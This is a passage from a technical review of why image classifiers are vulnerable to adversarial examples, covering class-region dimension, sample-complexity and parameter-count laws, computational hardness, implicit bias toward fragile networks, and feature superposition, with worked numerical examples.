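The main evidence is a comparison of 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional class regions, although they were not trained to have them. These regions were also further from random noise. Gradient ascent from noise covered a squared distance close to zero to reach the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 to reach the lowest-dimensional ones. The distances were slightly shorter when starting from natural images, but the ranking of networks was the same.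 Robust ImageNet networks followed the same trend at an 80% confidence threshold.

Even in the most robust networks, the class regions were still far from natural images in dimension, but some samples from them began to look like real objects. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the horse, dog and deer regions had participation ratios between 80 and 140, and samples from them showed recognisable animals. In another network, with 43% robust accuracy, the class regions had participation ratios from about 1,400 to 3,016, and samples from them looked like noise. A network can therefore become considerably more robust while some of its class regions still extend in almost every direction.

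CLIP does not output class probabilities in the same way, so Salvatore and colleagues instead required a similarity of at least 0.6 between an image and a caption. The regions had the same dimension whether the caption was meaningful or a string of random letters. A photograph typically reaches a similarity of only about 0.3 with a matching caption, so these regions consist of images that score much higher than ordinary photographs.

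Salvatore and colleagues compare the problem of adversarial examples with that of aligning AI systems with human intentions, as both require good behaviour over exponentially many possible inputs. They see adversarial examples as a warm-up for alignment, and warn that alignment may be even harder than this problem, which has gone unsolved for over a decade.

### What samples that start from noise can show

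The dimension estimates depend heavily on the starting images. A million images of uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 130,800 at ImageNet size. The estimates for standard networks were nearly identical. Gradient ascent needs only a tiny step to make such a network confident, so the samples are still almost the same noise images. If the search had started from plain-coloured images, which vary in only three ways, equally short steps would have produced a low estimate.

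The result shows that nearly every noise image is close to every class region of a standard network. But this closeness may explain the measured dimension, rather than the dimension explaining the closeness. The search has to travel much further in a robust network, so the samples can lose more of their initial randomness. Some correlation between distance and dimension would therefore appear whatever the true shape of the regions.

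The 90% confidence threshold also affects the networks differently. Robust networks are usually only 60 to 70% confident on test images they classify correctly, while standard networks are often at least 95% confident, so the threshold selects inputs that are unusually extreme for robust networks but ordinary for standard ones. Salvatore and colleagues also left out networks that hide their gradients, because sampling from them would have taken too much computation.

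The comparison with natural images is also uneven, because photographs of cats are only some of the pictures that people would call a cat. People still recognise a cat when faint noise is added in any direction, so the set of images they would call a cat extends in all 3,072 dimensions, though only a short way in most of them. Comparing how far the human and model regions extend in each direction would be fairer than counting the directions.

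An earlier study by two of the same researchers found the opposite relationship. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) searched random flat slices of image space for images that the network classified confidently. If a slice needs at least $d^*$ dimensions before it reliably meets a class region, the region's effective dimension is $D - d^*$. For a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, every class had an effective dimension above 3,000. Networks that were more accurate and more robust to ordinary image damage had higher-dimensional regions. Resistance to blur or noise differs from resistance to attacks, and the two studies' methods measure different things, so both results can be right. But together they make it hard to treat high dimension as a defect in itself. A direct test would train networks to have lower-dimensional class regions, without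 adversarial training, and measure whether their robust accuracy rises.

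## The view that ordinary training passes over robust classifiers

A robust image classifier may exist even though ordinary training never finds it. Human vision is the usual evidence for this. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four mutually exclusive reasons why every known learning algorithm might produce fragile classifiers:

- No robust classifier exists.
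- Finding one takes too much training data.
- There is enough data, but finding one takes too much computation.
- Researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.

The concentration theorems support the idea that no robust classifier exists. Anyone who thinks one does exist has to explain why training doesn't find it. There could be too little data or computation, the network could have too few parameters, or gradient descent could tend toward fragile solutions. A shortage of data, computation or parameters would also hold back adversarial training. The tendency of gradient descent matters most in ordinary training, where a robust classifier and a fragile one can have the same loss.

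### Too little data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a two-class problem in which the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is $y\theta$ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates. The vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The noise level $\sigma$ can be as large as a small multiple of $d^{1/4}$.

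A learner who sees one example can multiply it by its label and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Most of these weights are badly wrong, but on a new input the errors largely cancel. An attacker can choose changes that line up with the errors, so that they add up instead. Suppose $d = 3{,}072$, $\sigma = 4$, every coordinate of $\theta$ is 1 or −1, and the attacker can change each coordinate by 0.5. Averaging more examples makes the weights more accurate, with these results:

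| Examples averaged | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 2% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | about 74% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | about 99% |

Schmidt and colleagues proved that when $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. The averaging rule succeeds with a constant multiple of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of nearly one half, no better than always giving the same answer.

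In the proof of the lower bound, the attacker computes the best estimate of $\theta$ from the training examples and shifts each new input by that estimate, against its label. Given only those examples, the shifted inputs of the two classes follow the same distribution, so no classifier trained on them can separate the classes. When examples are few, the best estimate is close to zero and the shift stays within the attacker's budget. The same shift works against every learning algorithm, so the data model also produces universal perturbations that transfer between classifiers.

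How many extra examples robustness requires depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is exactly 1 or −1, and noise flips some of them. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more for robustness. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer of 1 and −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first can be robust after one example. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of training digits it needed for robustness. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. This could help explain why adversarial training reduces accuracy so little on digits.

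Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks adversarially on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which has more than 600,000 images of house numbers. Reaching a given accuracy under attack always took more training images than reaching the same accuracy without an attack. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified nearly all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. It classified about 87% of unmodified test images correctly, so it was mostly its robustness that failed to generalise.

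That gap is good evidence that a shortage of data limits adversarial training, but much weaker evidence about ordinary training. Gilmer and colleagues trained their sphere classifier on 50 million examples, and it remained fragile. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, ordinary training produces a fragile classifier even with unlimited data. More data fixes the problem in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues partly because each class is a single round cluster, and the most accurate linear rule for separating such clusters is also robust.

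Bubeck and colleagues argued that a shortage of data is probably not the main obstacle. Suppose a list of candidate classifiers contains a robust one. A learner with unlimited computing time can try them all and keep the one with the lowest robust error on the training set. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The hard case of Schmidt and colleagues amounts to about $2^d$ possible tasks, so a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough. Bubeck and colleagues proved similar results for images produced by neural generators.

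Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that in the worst case over all data distributions, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. For both, the number is proportional to the VC dimension of the set of candidate classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. This is consistent with the result of Schmidt and colleagues, who showed that robust learning needs more examples for one particular distribution. Linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions need a number of examples proportional to $d$ in the worst case, with or without an attacker. The normal model makes ordinary learning unusually easy but helps robust learning less.

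The learner in this proof runs adversarial training repeatedly, each time on a random subset of the training set that includes each example with probability one half. It then classifies every input by a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. Suppose some classifier in the learner's set of possible classifiers fits the data robustly. Suppose also that, when an example is left out of training, the vote gets a perturbed copy of it wrong. Then at least half of the classifiers trained without the example are wrong on that copy, whereas every classifier trained with it is right, because it fits all permitted changes. The pattern of errors therefore reveals which examples were missing from a subset. A set of classifiers with VC dimension $D$ can produce only a limited number of patterns, and a counting argument shows that at most $60D$ examples can fail in this way.

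The exact procedure averages over all $2^m$ subsets of $m$ training examples, which is impossible for a real dataset. The bound is also uninformative when the VC dimension exceeds the number of images, as it does for most deep image classifiers. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) also uses votes over subsets, and aims to reduce how often a learner must run robust training. In an earlier data-efficient method, the number of runs grew exponentially with the VC dimension.

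### Too few parameters

A network can be large enough to fit its training data but too small to fit them smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured smoothness with the Lipschitz constant, the largest amount by which the output can change per unit of L2 change in the input. They considered $n$ training examples with noisy labels and inputs of length about 1 in $d$ dimensions. If a model with $p$ parameters fits the labels clearly more closely than the noise level, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

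$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. About $n$ parameters are normally enough to fit $n$ labels, but a Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about $nd$. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values each, $nd$ is about 154 million. A model with 1.5 million parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10.

The proof first bounds the probability that a single function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits random labels of 1 and −1. The data must satisfy isoperimetry, which here means that any slowly changing function is almost constant on nearly all inputs. Therefore, either the inputs where $f$ equals 1 or those where it equals −1 have total probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. Since both labels occur many times, the chance that $f$ fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters of limited size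 can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, so unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, it is very unlikely that any of them fits.

The bound is nearly the best possible. A model can store every training image with its label, which takes only $n(d+1)$ numbers, and place a smooth bump of the right sign around each image. Random inputs in many dimensions lie far apart, so the bumps do not overlap.

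Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, but called the comparison highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Because images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, Bubeck and Sellke replaced MNIST's 784 pixel dimensions with an effective dimension between 15 and 150. The law then predicts that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. The same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. The MNIST match is only weak support for the law because the range of effective dimensions is so wide.

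Several of the law's conditions are far from ordinary image classification:

- The labels must be noisy and the model must fit part of the noise. A smooth classifier with few parameters may otherwise exist, and stopping training early also avoids the conclusion.
- The law concerns the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. It does not prove that the slope is steep near natural images, or that a small change there alters the answer.
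- It uses L2 length and squared error, while most experiments use the L-infinity norm and a classification loss.

Later work relaxes some of the law's conditions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped isoperimetry and obtained a weaker bound, of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, for any data in a bounded region. They also proved a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ for any number of parameters, but for CIFAR-10 this is about 1.004, which excludes very little. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the original bound for distributions whose extreme values are more common than isoperimetry allows, but requires an extra condition on the model. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the law, up to a logarithmic factor, for two-layer ReLU networks with weights of any size. Bubeck and Sellke had shown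 that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate it.

*Does Order Matter* (2026) credits Das and colleagues with extending the law to a family of losses that includes common classification losses. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves a version for the zero-one loss. It finds that a classifier with too few parameters for its data has either a steep score or low confidence in its answers.

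These results all show that a network must be large to be smooth, but not that a large network will be smooth. Larger networks tend to gain more from adversarial training, but a large network trained in the ordinary way, such as CLIP, can still be fragile.

### Too much computation

Even with enough data and a large enough model, finding the robust classifier could take too long. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task in $d$ dimensions with three properties:

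- A simple linear rule is accurate but not robust, and a learner can find it quickly.
- A robust rule exists, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to identify it.
- No efficient algorithm of a very common type can find any robust rule, even for small changes.

The common type is the statistical-query algorithm, which uses averages over the data rather than individual examples. Each query specifies a quantity and returns its average with a small error. Logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent are all of this type. For the constructed task, the number of queries such an algorithm needs grows exponentially with $d$, even if the answers are exponentially precise.

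The inputs look almost exactly like normally distributed noise. In a few hidden directions, chosen at random, the two classes are well separated, but their averages, variances and many higher moments match those of the noise. An algorithm given the hidden directions could classify robustly, but one given only averages would have almost no information about which directions to use.

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) strengthened the result in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. In their task, the robust rule withstands changes about as large as the inputs themselves, but finding that rule is hard under a standard cryptographic assumption. The result therefore no longer depends on the statistical-query model.

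Such tasks prove that computation can be the obstacle to robustness, but nobody has shown that photographs resemble them. The tasks were designed to hide the robust rule, whereas the shapes and colours that people use to recognise objects are easy to see. Adversarial training, which also relies on gradient averages, finds partly robust image classifiers, so it can learn at least some of the robust structure in photographs.

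For simpler tasks, learning a robust classifier can take almost no extra time. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) gives an algorithm that does nearly as well as the best linear classifier when some labels are wrong, and also keeps most inputs away from the decision boundary. The inputs must follow a log-concave distribution, such as the normal distribution. The running time is about $d^{1/\tau^2}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $\tau$ is the permitted excess error. This nearly matches the best known method without robustness. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) extends efficient robust learning from linear classifiers to a broader set in which few inputs lie near the boundary. These algorithms are efficient only in theory. For $\tau = 0.1$, the exponent in $d^{1/\tau^2}$ is about 100, which is impractical in 3,072 dimensions.

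### One hundred clusters

The remaining possibility is that a robust network exists and would be easy to write down, but gradient descent finds a fragile one with the same training loss. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved that this happens for clustered data. Each of $k$ clusters has a centre of length $\sqrt d$ and belongs to one of two classes. The centres are nearly at right angles to one another, and every input is a centre plus some Gaussian noise. Each training input is labelled with its class but not its cluster.

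Consider an example with $d = 3{,}072$ and 100 clusters, 50 in each class, whose centres are exactly at right angles to one another. Each centre then has length 55.4, and any two are 78.4 apart. If two centres have different labels, no classifier can withstand changes of more than half that distance, 39.2, at both of them.

The robust network of Frei and colleagues has one hidden unit for each cluster. For the centre $\mu_j$, the unit computes

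$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{4}{d}\,\mu_j\cdot x - 2\Big).$$

Each unit outputs 2 at its own centre and 0 at any other centre, where its input is −2. The network adds the outputs of the positive-class units and subtracts those of the negative-class units. An attacker who starts at a positive centre must move 27.7 to bring the network's output to zero, and 39.2 to make it negative.

The averaged network merges all the clusters of a class:

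$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in +}\mu_j\cdot x\Big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in -}\mu_j\cdot x\Big).$$

The classifier is also right at every centre. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, the classifier mislabels fewer than one input in ten million. But an attacker who starts at a positive centre can subtract 1% of every positive centre and add 1% of every negative one. The 50 subtractions halve the positive term, the 50 additions raise the negative term to the same level, and the output reaches zero. The 100 steps are at right angles and each has length 0.55, so the combined change has a length of only $\sqrt{100}\times 0.55$, or about 5.5.

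The averaged rule therefore fails at one seventh of the largest possible distance, and the ratio worsens as $\sqrt{k/2}$ when the number of clusters grows. The attack adds up many small changes, as in the linear explanation, but here it works because of how the network combines its evidence. Each cluster centre is a real and robust feature, and only their sum is fragile. A classifier can be both accurate and robust here, unlike in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

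### Why gradient descent prefers small weights

The proof that training finds fragile networks uses a known result about implicit bias. When a two-layer ReLU network has fitted all its training examples and gradient descent continues with very small steps, the weights keep growing but their proportions settle down. Those proportions satisfy the first-order conditions for a solution of

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i)\ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i .$$

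Roughly, training favours networks that reach a given score with the smallest weights. Small weights put the decision boundary of a linear classifier as far as possible from the training points, but they don't necessarily do this in a network with hidden units.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate the difference with $d$ training points at right angles to one another, each of length $\sqrt d$, half of them labelled positive. A robust network has one hidden unit per point, with weights $2x_i/d$ and a bias of −1. Another network has weights $x_i/d$ and no biases. Both score exactly 1 or −1 on every training point, but the one without biases is preferable under the rule because its weights are half as large. In the robust network, the biases keep each unit firmly switched off at the other points. Without them, a tiny change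 to the input can switch on half of the units at once. In 3,072 dimensions, a change of length 2.8 is enough to make the second network's answer wrong, while the robust network withstands changes of up to 27.7.

Vardi and colleagues proved that every network satisfying the first-order conditions has this weakness, at any width, if the training points are nearly at right angles to each other and few compared with $d$. One perturbation, a weighted sum of the training points with their labels, works on all the points and on every network that training might reach, so it is both universal and transferable. In simulations, the weakness also appeared with up to $d^{1.5}$ training points, many more than the theorem allows, and networks with 100 to 8,000 hidden units were about equally fragile.

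Their theorem concerns attacks on the training points. Frei and colleagues extended it to new test inputs and much larger training sets by assuming that the data form clusters. The network again generalises well, but a change of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ reverses its answer on nearly every input. Adding parameters does not help, so making these networks as large as Bubeck and Sellke's law requires would not by itself make them robust.

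*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tracks gradient descent step by step instead of relying on where it ends up. When the starting weights are small and the cluster centres are exactly perpendicular, the weights of every positive hidden unit approach a multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and those of every negative unit approach a multiple of the sum of the negative centres, so the network becomes almost exactly the averaged one above. In a simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, each hidden unit was about equally aligned with all five centres of its class.

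Both theorems have very strict conditions at the size of real images. For 100 perpendicular clusters in 3,072 dimensions, the assumption of Frei and colleagues holds only if the noise has a standard deviation of at most about 0.0012 per coordinate. An input would then typically lie within 0.07 of its centre, while the centres are 78 apart. Li and colleagues assume that $d$ is at least of order $k^{10}$. If the constant were 1, 3,072 dimensions would allow only two clusters, and 100 clusters would need $10^{20}$ dimensions. The distances of 5.5 and 39.2 in the example are correct for the two rules, but no theorem guarantees that training finds the averaged rule there.

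Photographs also do not form such clusters of pixel values. If they did, copying the label of the nearest training image would be accurate and robust, but that method works poorly on photographs of objects. Clusters are more plausible in the last hidden layers of a trained network, where images of one class gather. But the proofs assume that the attacker changes the clustered inputs directly, whereas an attacker who changes pixels slightly can cause a large change in those layers. Image classifiers also have many more than two layers, and training may favour different solutions in networks with residual connections or normalisation.

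### Tests with finer labels

If a network averages clusters because the labels do not distinguish them, finer labels should help. Li and colleagues proved this for their clustered data. When the training labels identify the cluster, gradient descent gives each cluster its own hidden units. Adding up the cluster probabilities for each class then yields a two-class classifier with the best possible robustness, up to a constant factor. Finer labels alone do not guarantee this, because another network labels every cluster correctly and is as fragile as the averaged one. The theorem also depends on gradient descent's tendency to find the robust network.

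They tested the prediction on real images by merging the ten MNIST classes into odd and even digits, and the ten CIFAR-10 classes into the first five and the last five. They trained one ResNet-18 on the two merged labels and another on all ten labels, then added up the second network's scores within each group so that the two could be compared on the same task. Neither network had any adversarial training, but the one trained on ten labels was more robust on both datasets under PGD attacks with increasing L2 budgets.

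To check for averaging, researchers retrained only the last two layers of a network already trained on CIFAR-10. When the ten classes were grouped under two labels, five classes to each, each weight vector was about equally aligned with the average features of all five classes in its group. With ten labels, each was aligned mainly with one class. This matches the theory, but the test covered only the final layers, which used features the network had already learned from all ten labels.

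Finer labels can also help for other reasons. They carry more information about each image, and a network that must tell cats from dogs may learn more about shapes in general. The gain is also limited, since ordinary networks are fragile even when trained on all ten CIFAR-10 labels or a thousand ImageNet labels. A defender of feature averaging can reply that each class still contains many unlabelled kinds of picture. Testing that reply would require labelling those kinds and measuring how much robustness rises with the number of labels.

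Changing the network is another way to discourage averaging. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, raised each hidden unit's output to a power $p$ and rescaled it, so that a unit responds much less to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights. In their simulations, units learned the class averages when $p = 1$, which is the ordinary ReLU, and individual clusters when $p = 3$. In the example with 100 clusters, the rule based on averages fails at a distance of 5.5 and the rule based on clusters at 39.2. Min and Vidal conjectured that training leads to these rules but did not prove it. Li and colleagues later proved a version of the conjecture for the ordinary ReLU, and Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, credit Min and Vidal with a later proof that the modified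 units lead to robust solutions.

On real data, larger values of $p$ made two-layer networks more robust at separating odd from even MNIST digits, with slightly higher ordinary accuracy. They also helped on Caltech256 photographs, which a pretrained network had first converted into features. But the units did not learn individual digits on MNIST, so that gain did not come from the mechanism in the theory. Min and Vidal found that the hidden features were more varied and suggested this as the reason.

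Even when gradient descent is biased towards a robust solution, it may approach that solution slowly. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied a network with two ReLU units and two training points, at −1 and 1. The best decision boundary is at 0, and gradient descent moves towards it, but after $t$ steps the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion. The researchers call this prohibitively slow and expect larger networks to be no faster.

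The effect of slow convergence depends on how close the boundary already is to the midpoint. In the formula, the boundary's distance from the midpoint is a constant set by the starting weights, divided by the difference between the two units' weights, and that difference grows like $\ln t$. If the constant is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, the boundary is about 0.04 from the midpoint after a million steps, and both training points already have 96% of the best possible margin. Slow convergence on this scale cannot explain why real image classifiers fail when an input moves by a small fraction of the distance between classes.

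## The view that networks pack too many features into too few dimensions

The averaged network in the cluster example merges its features even though 3,072 dimensions have ample room for all 100 of them. A layer may also store more features than it has dimensions, so that the features' directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. The overlaps do little harm on ordinary images because few features are present at once, but an attacker can choose a change that makes many small overlaps add up.

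Here, "feature" means a property of the input, such as a floppy ear or a curved edge, that a layer represents as a direction. This is narrower than the meaning used by Ilyas and colleagues. The outputs of a layer's units, called activations, form a vector. On this view, the vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. A layer of 512 units can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can have far more that are nearly at right angles.

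### Adding up the overlaps

Suppose feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $w_i$ of length 1. A later layer can read off the strength by projecting the activation vector $h$ onto $w_i$, which gives

$$w_i\cdot h = a_i + \sum_{j\ne i} a_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. If 100 features have random directions in 20 dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is 1/20, so a typical overlap is about 0.22, positive or negative. If an image contains one other feature, at strength 1, the reading for the target feature is off by about 0.22. A ReLU unit with a bias of −0.5 sets nearly all these false readings to zero, but it also lowers true readings by 0.5.

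Now let an attacker change the strengths of the other 99 features by a total L2 length of 1, without touching the target. The best choice is to change each feature in proportion to its overlap with the target. Before any threshold, the reading then moves by

$$\sqrt{\sum_{j\ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2} \approx \sqrt{99/20} \approx 2.2 .$$

Each feature changes by only about 0.1, and the bias of −0.5 hardly helps. A random change of the same length would typically move the reading by 0.22. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, with features instead of pixels.

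Arranging the directions more evenly makes little difference. For $n$ features in $m$ dimensions, a feature's squared overlaps with all the others sum to at least $n/m - 1$ on average. This bound is 4 in the example, which still gives a shift of 2. If this is how attacks work, vulnerability should depend on the number of features per dimension. But the example lets the attacker change the features directly, while an attacker of an image classifier can change only pixels, and the earlier layers determine how far a small change in pixels moves the features.

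### Vulnerability in toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Each feature is zero with some probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. Without the ReLU, and with equally important features, the training loss behaves roughly like

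$$\sum_i \big(1-\|w_i\|^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i\ne j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 ,$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W$. The first sum penalises features that the network fails to store, and the second penalises overlap. A linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

When only one feature is present, the ReLU makes negative overlaps harmless by turning negative readings into zero, and a negative bias lets it do the same for small positive ones. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when all five were always present. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon.

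Overlap between features raises the average loss only when it harms predictions on ordinary inputs, and the feature combinations an attacker uses almost never occur in those inputs. More data may not help, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data.

Elhage and colleagues attacked these networks with changes of up to 10% of the average input's L2 length. They calculated the attacks from the weights because gradient descent did poorly on very sparse data, where most ReLU units output zero and have no slope. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They measured that number as the sum of the squared lengths $\|w_i\|^2$ divided by $m$, since a stored feature has a length near 1 and an ignored one has a length near 0. The measure doesn't carry over to ordinary classifiers, where rescaling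 the weights can change it without changing any label. In the toy model, the same weights store and recover the features, which fixes their scale. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, went further and proposed that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, varying how often each feature was present, from 100% of the time down to 10%. Sparser features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability. The correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99 under the attack used by Elhage and colleagues. Under a gradient attack, vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, so that each overlapped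 with only one other.

Changing the sparsity changes the data as well as how tightly the features are packed, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should bias the result against their hypothesis, because sparser inputs activate fewer units for an attacker to exploit. Giving an attacker more features to manipulate makes little difference by itself in the toy model, because when features don't overlap, an input change of a given length produces about the same total error however many features it is spread over.

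### Adversarial training and the number of features

If overlap makes networks fragile, adversarial training should reduce it, and in the toy model it did. Gorton and Lewis trained networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, and these networks stored fewer features per dimension at a given sparsity. In the two networks they compared in detail, features interfered with each other about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Elhage and colleagues had also reduced superposition this way, but eliminating it took attacks as large as 80% of the input's length.

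The robust networks were often less vulnerable than expected from their superposition, measured as the number of features per dimension. If that number alone determined vulnerability, a robust and an ordinary network with the same number would be equally easy to attack. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some patterns of overlap between features are safer than others.

The drop in superposition may also be a side effect of robustness. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated the toy experiment with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. Adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. Elimadi equates the weak features with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues and concludes that a network that drops them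 has fewer features to pack. The set-up makes this outcome likely, because the attack budget is roughly 0.9 to 1.4 and a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker could easily erase one. Still, adversarial training in this experiment removes features because they are fragile, and superposition falls as a result.

Nobody can count the features of a real network directly, so Gorton and Lewis used a proxy based on sparse autoencoders to test ResNet18, a standard image classifier. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, here eight times the size of the layer. They took ImageNet networks that others had trained with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and let the autoencoder use 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time. With all three limits, the activations of the more robust networks were easier to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis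 would expect this if those networks had less superposition, and they could think of no other cause.

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) object that the proxy has untested confounds. One possible confound is that a robust network responds less to fine texture. Its activations would then vary in fewer ways and be easier to reconstruct, whether or not the remaining features overlap.

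Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary directions an image activates. In the last stage of ResNet18, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by activating many interfering features. The fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. This method also fools ordinary networks, so an attack apparently does not need to activate many extra features.

A different measure gave a different answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also trained sparse autoencoders, but calculated an "effective" number of features,

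$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation. Four equally active features count as 4, while four with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as about 2.6. Adversarial training up to doubled this number on two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones.

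Bereska and colleagues conclude that robustness does not always go with less superposition. Their method has its own weakness, since it measures how evenly activity is spread over the dictionary, not how much the directions overlap. The two ResNet results may be compatible, because ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and Bereska and colleagues found that the effect of adversarial training shifts towards fewer features as tasks get harder.

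### Predicting the shape of an attack

Superposition should also determine what a successful perturbation looks like. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task. Each class has its own block of input numbers, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input into $m$ dimensions and computes a score for each class $c$ from a direction $w_c$. For a given L2 length, the change that most favours class $t$ over class $s$ alters the inputs of class $c$ in proportion to

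$$w_c\cdot(w_t - w_s).$$

Suppose a network represents three classes, with one input each, by vectors in two dimensions, where $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1)$. If $w_3 = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the third input. If $w_3 = (1, -1)/\sqrt2$, the attack changes the three inputs in the ratio $-1 : 1 : -1.41$. The largest change is then to the third input, which has nothing to do with either class. This could explain why adversarial perturbations look arbitrary.

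The perturbations that PGD found closely matched the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a gradient attack on a linear network would follow much the same formula even if no directions overlapped.

The controls are more informative. The true class is known after any change, so Stevinson and colleagues could count only the attacks that left it the same. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, its class directions were at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no such attack. With fewer dimensions, robust accuracy fell as the packing increased:

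| Robust accuracy | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes alone does not explain the drop. Ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%, but eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1%.

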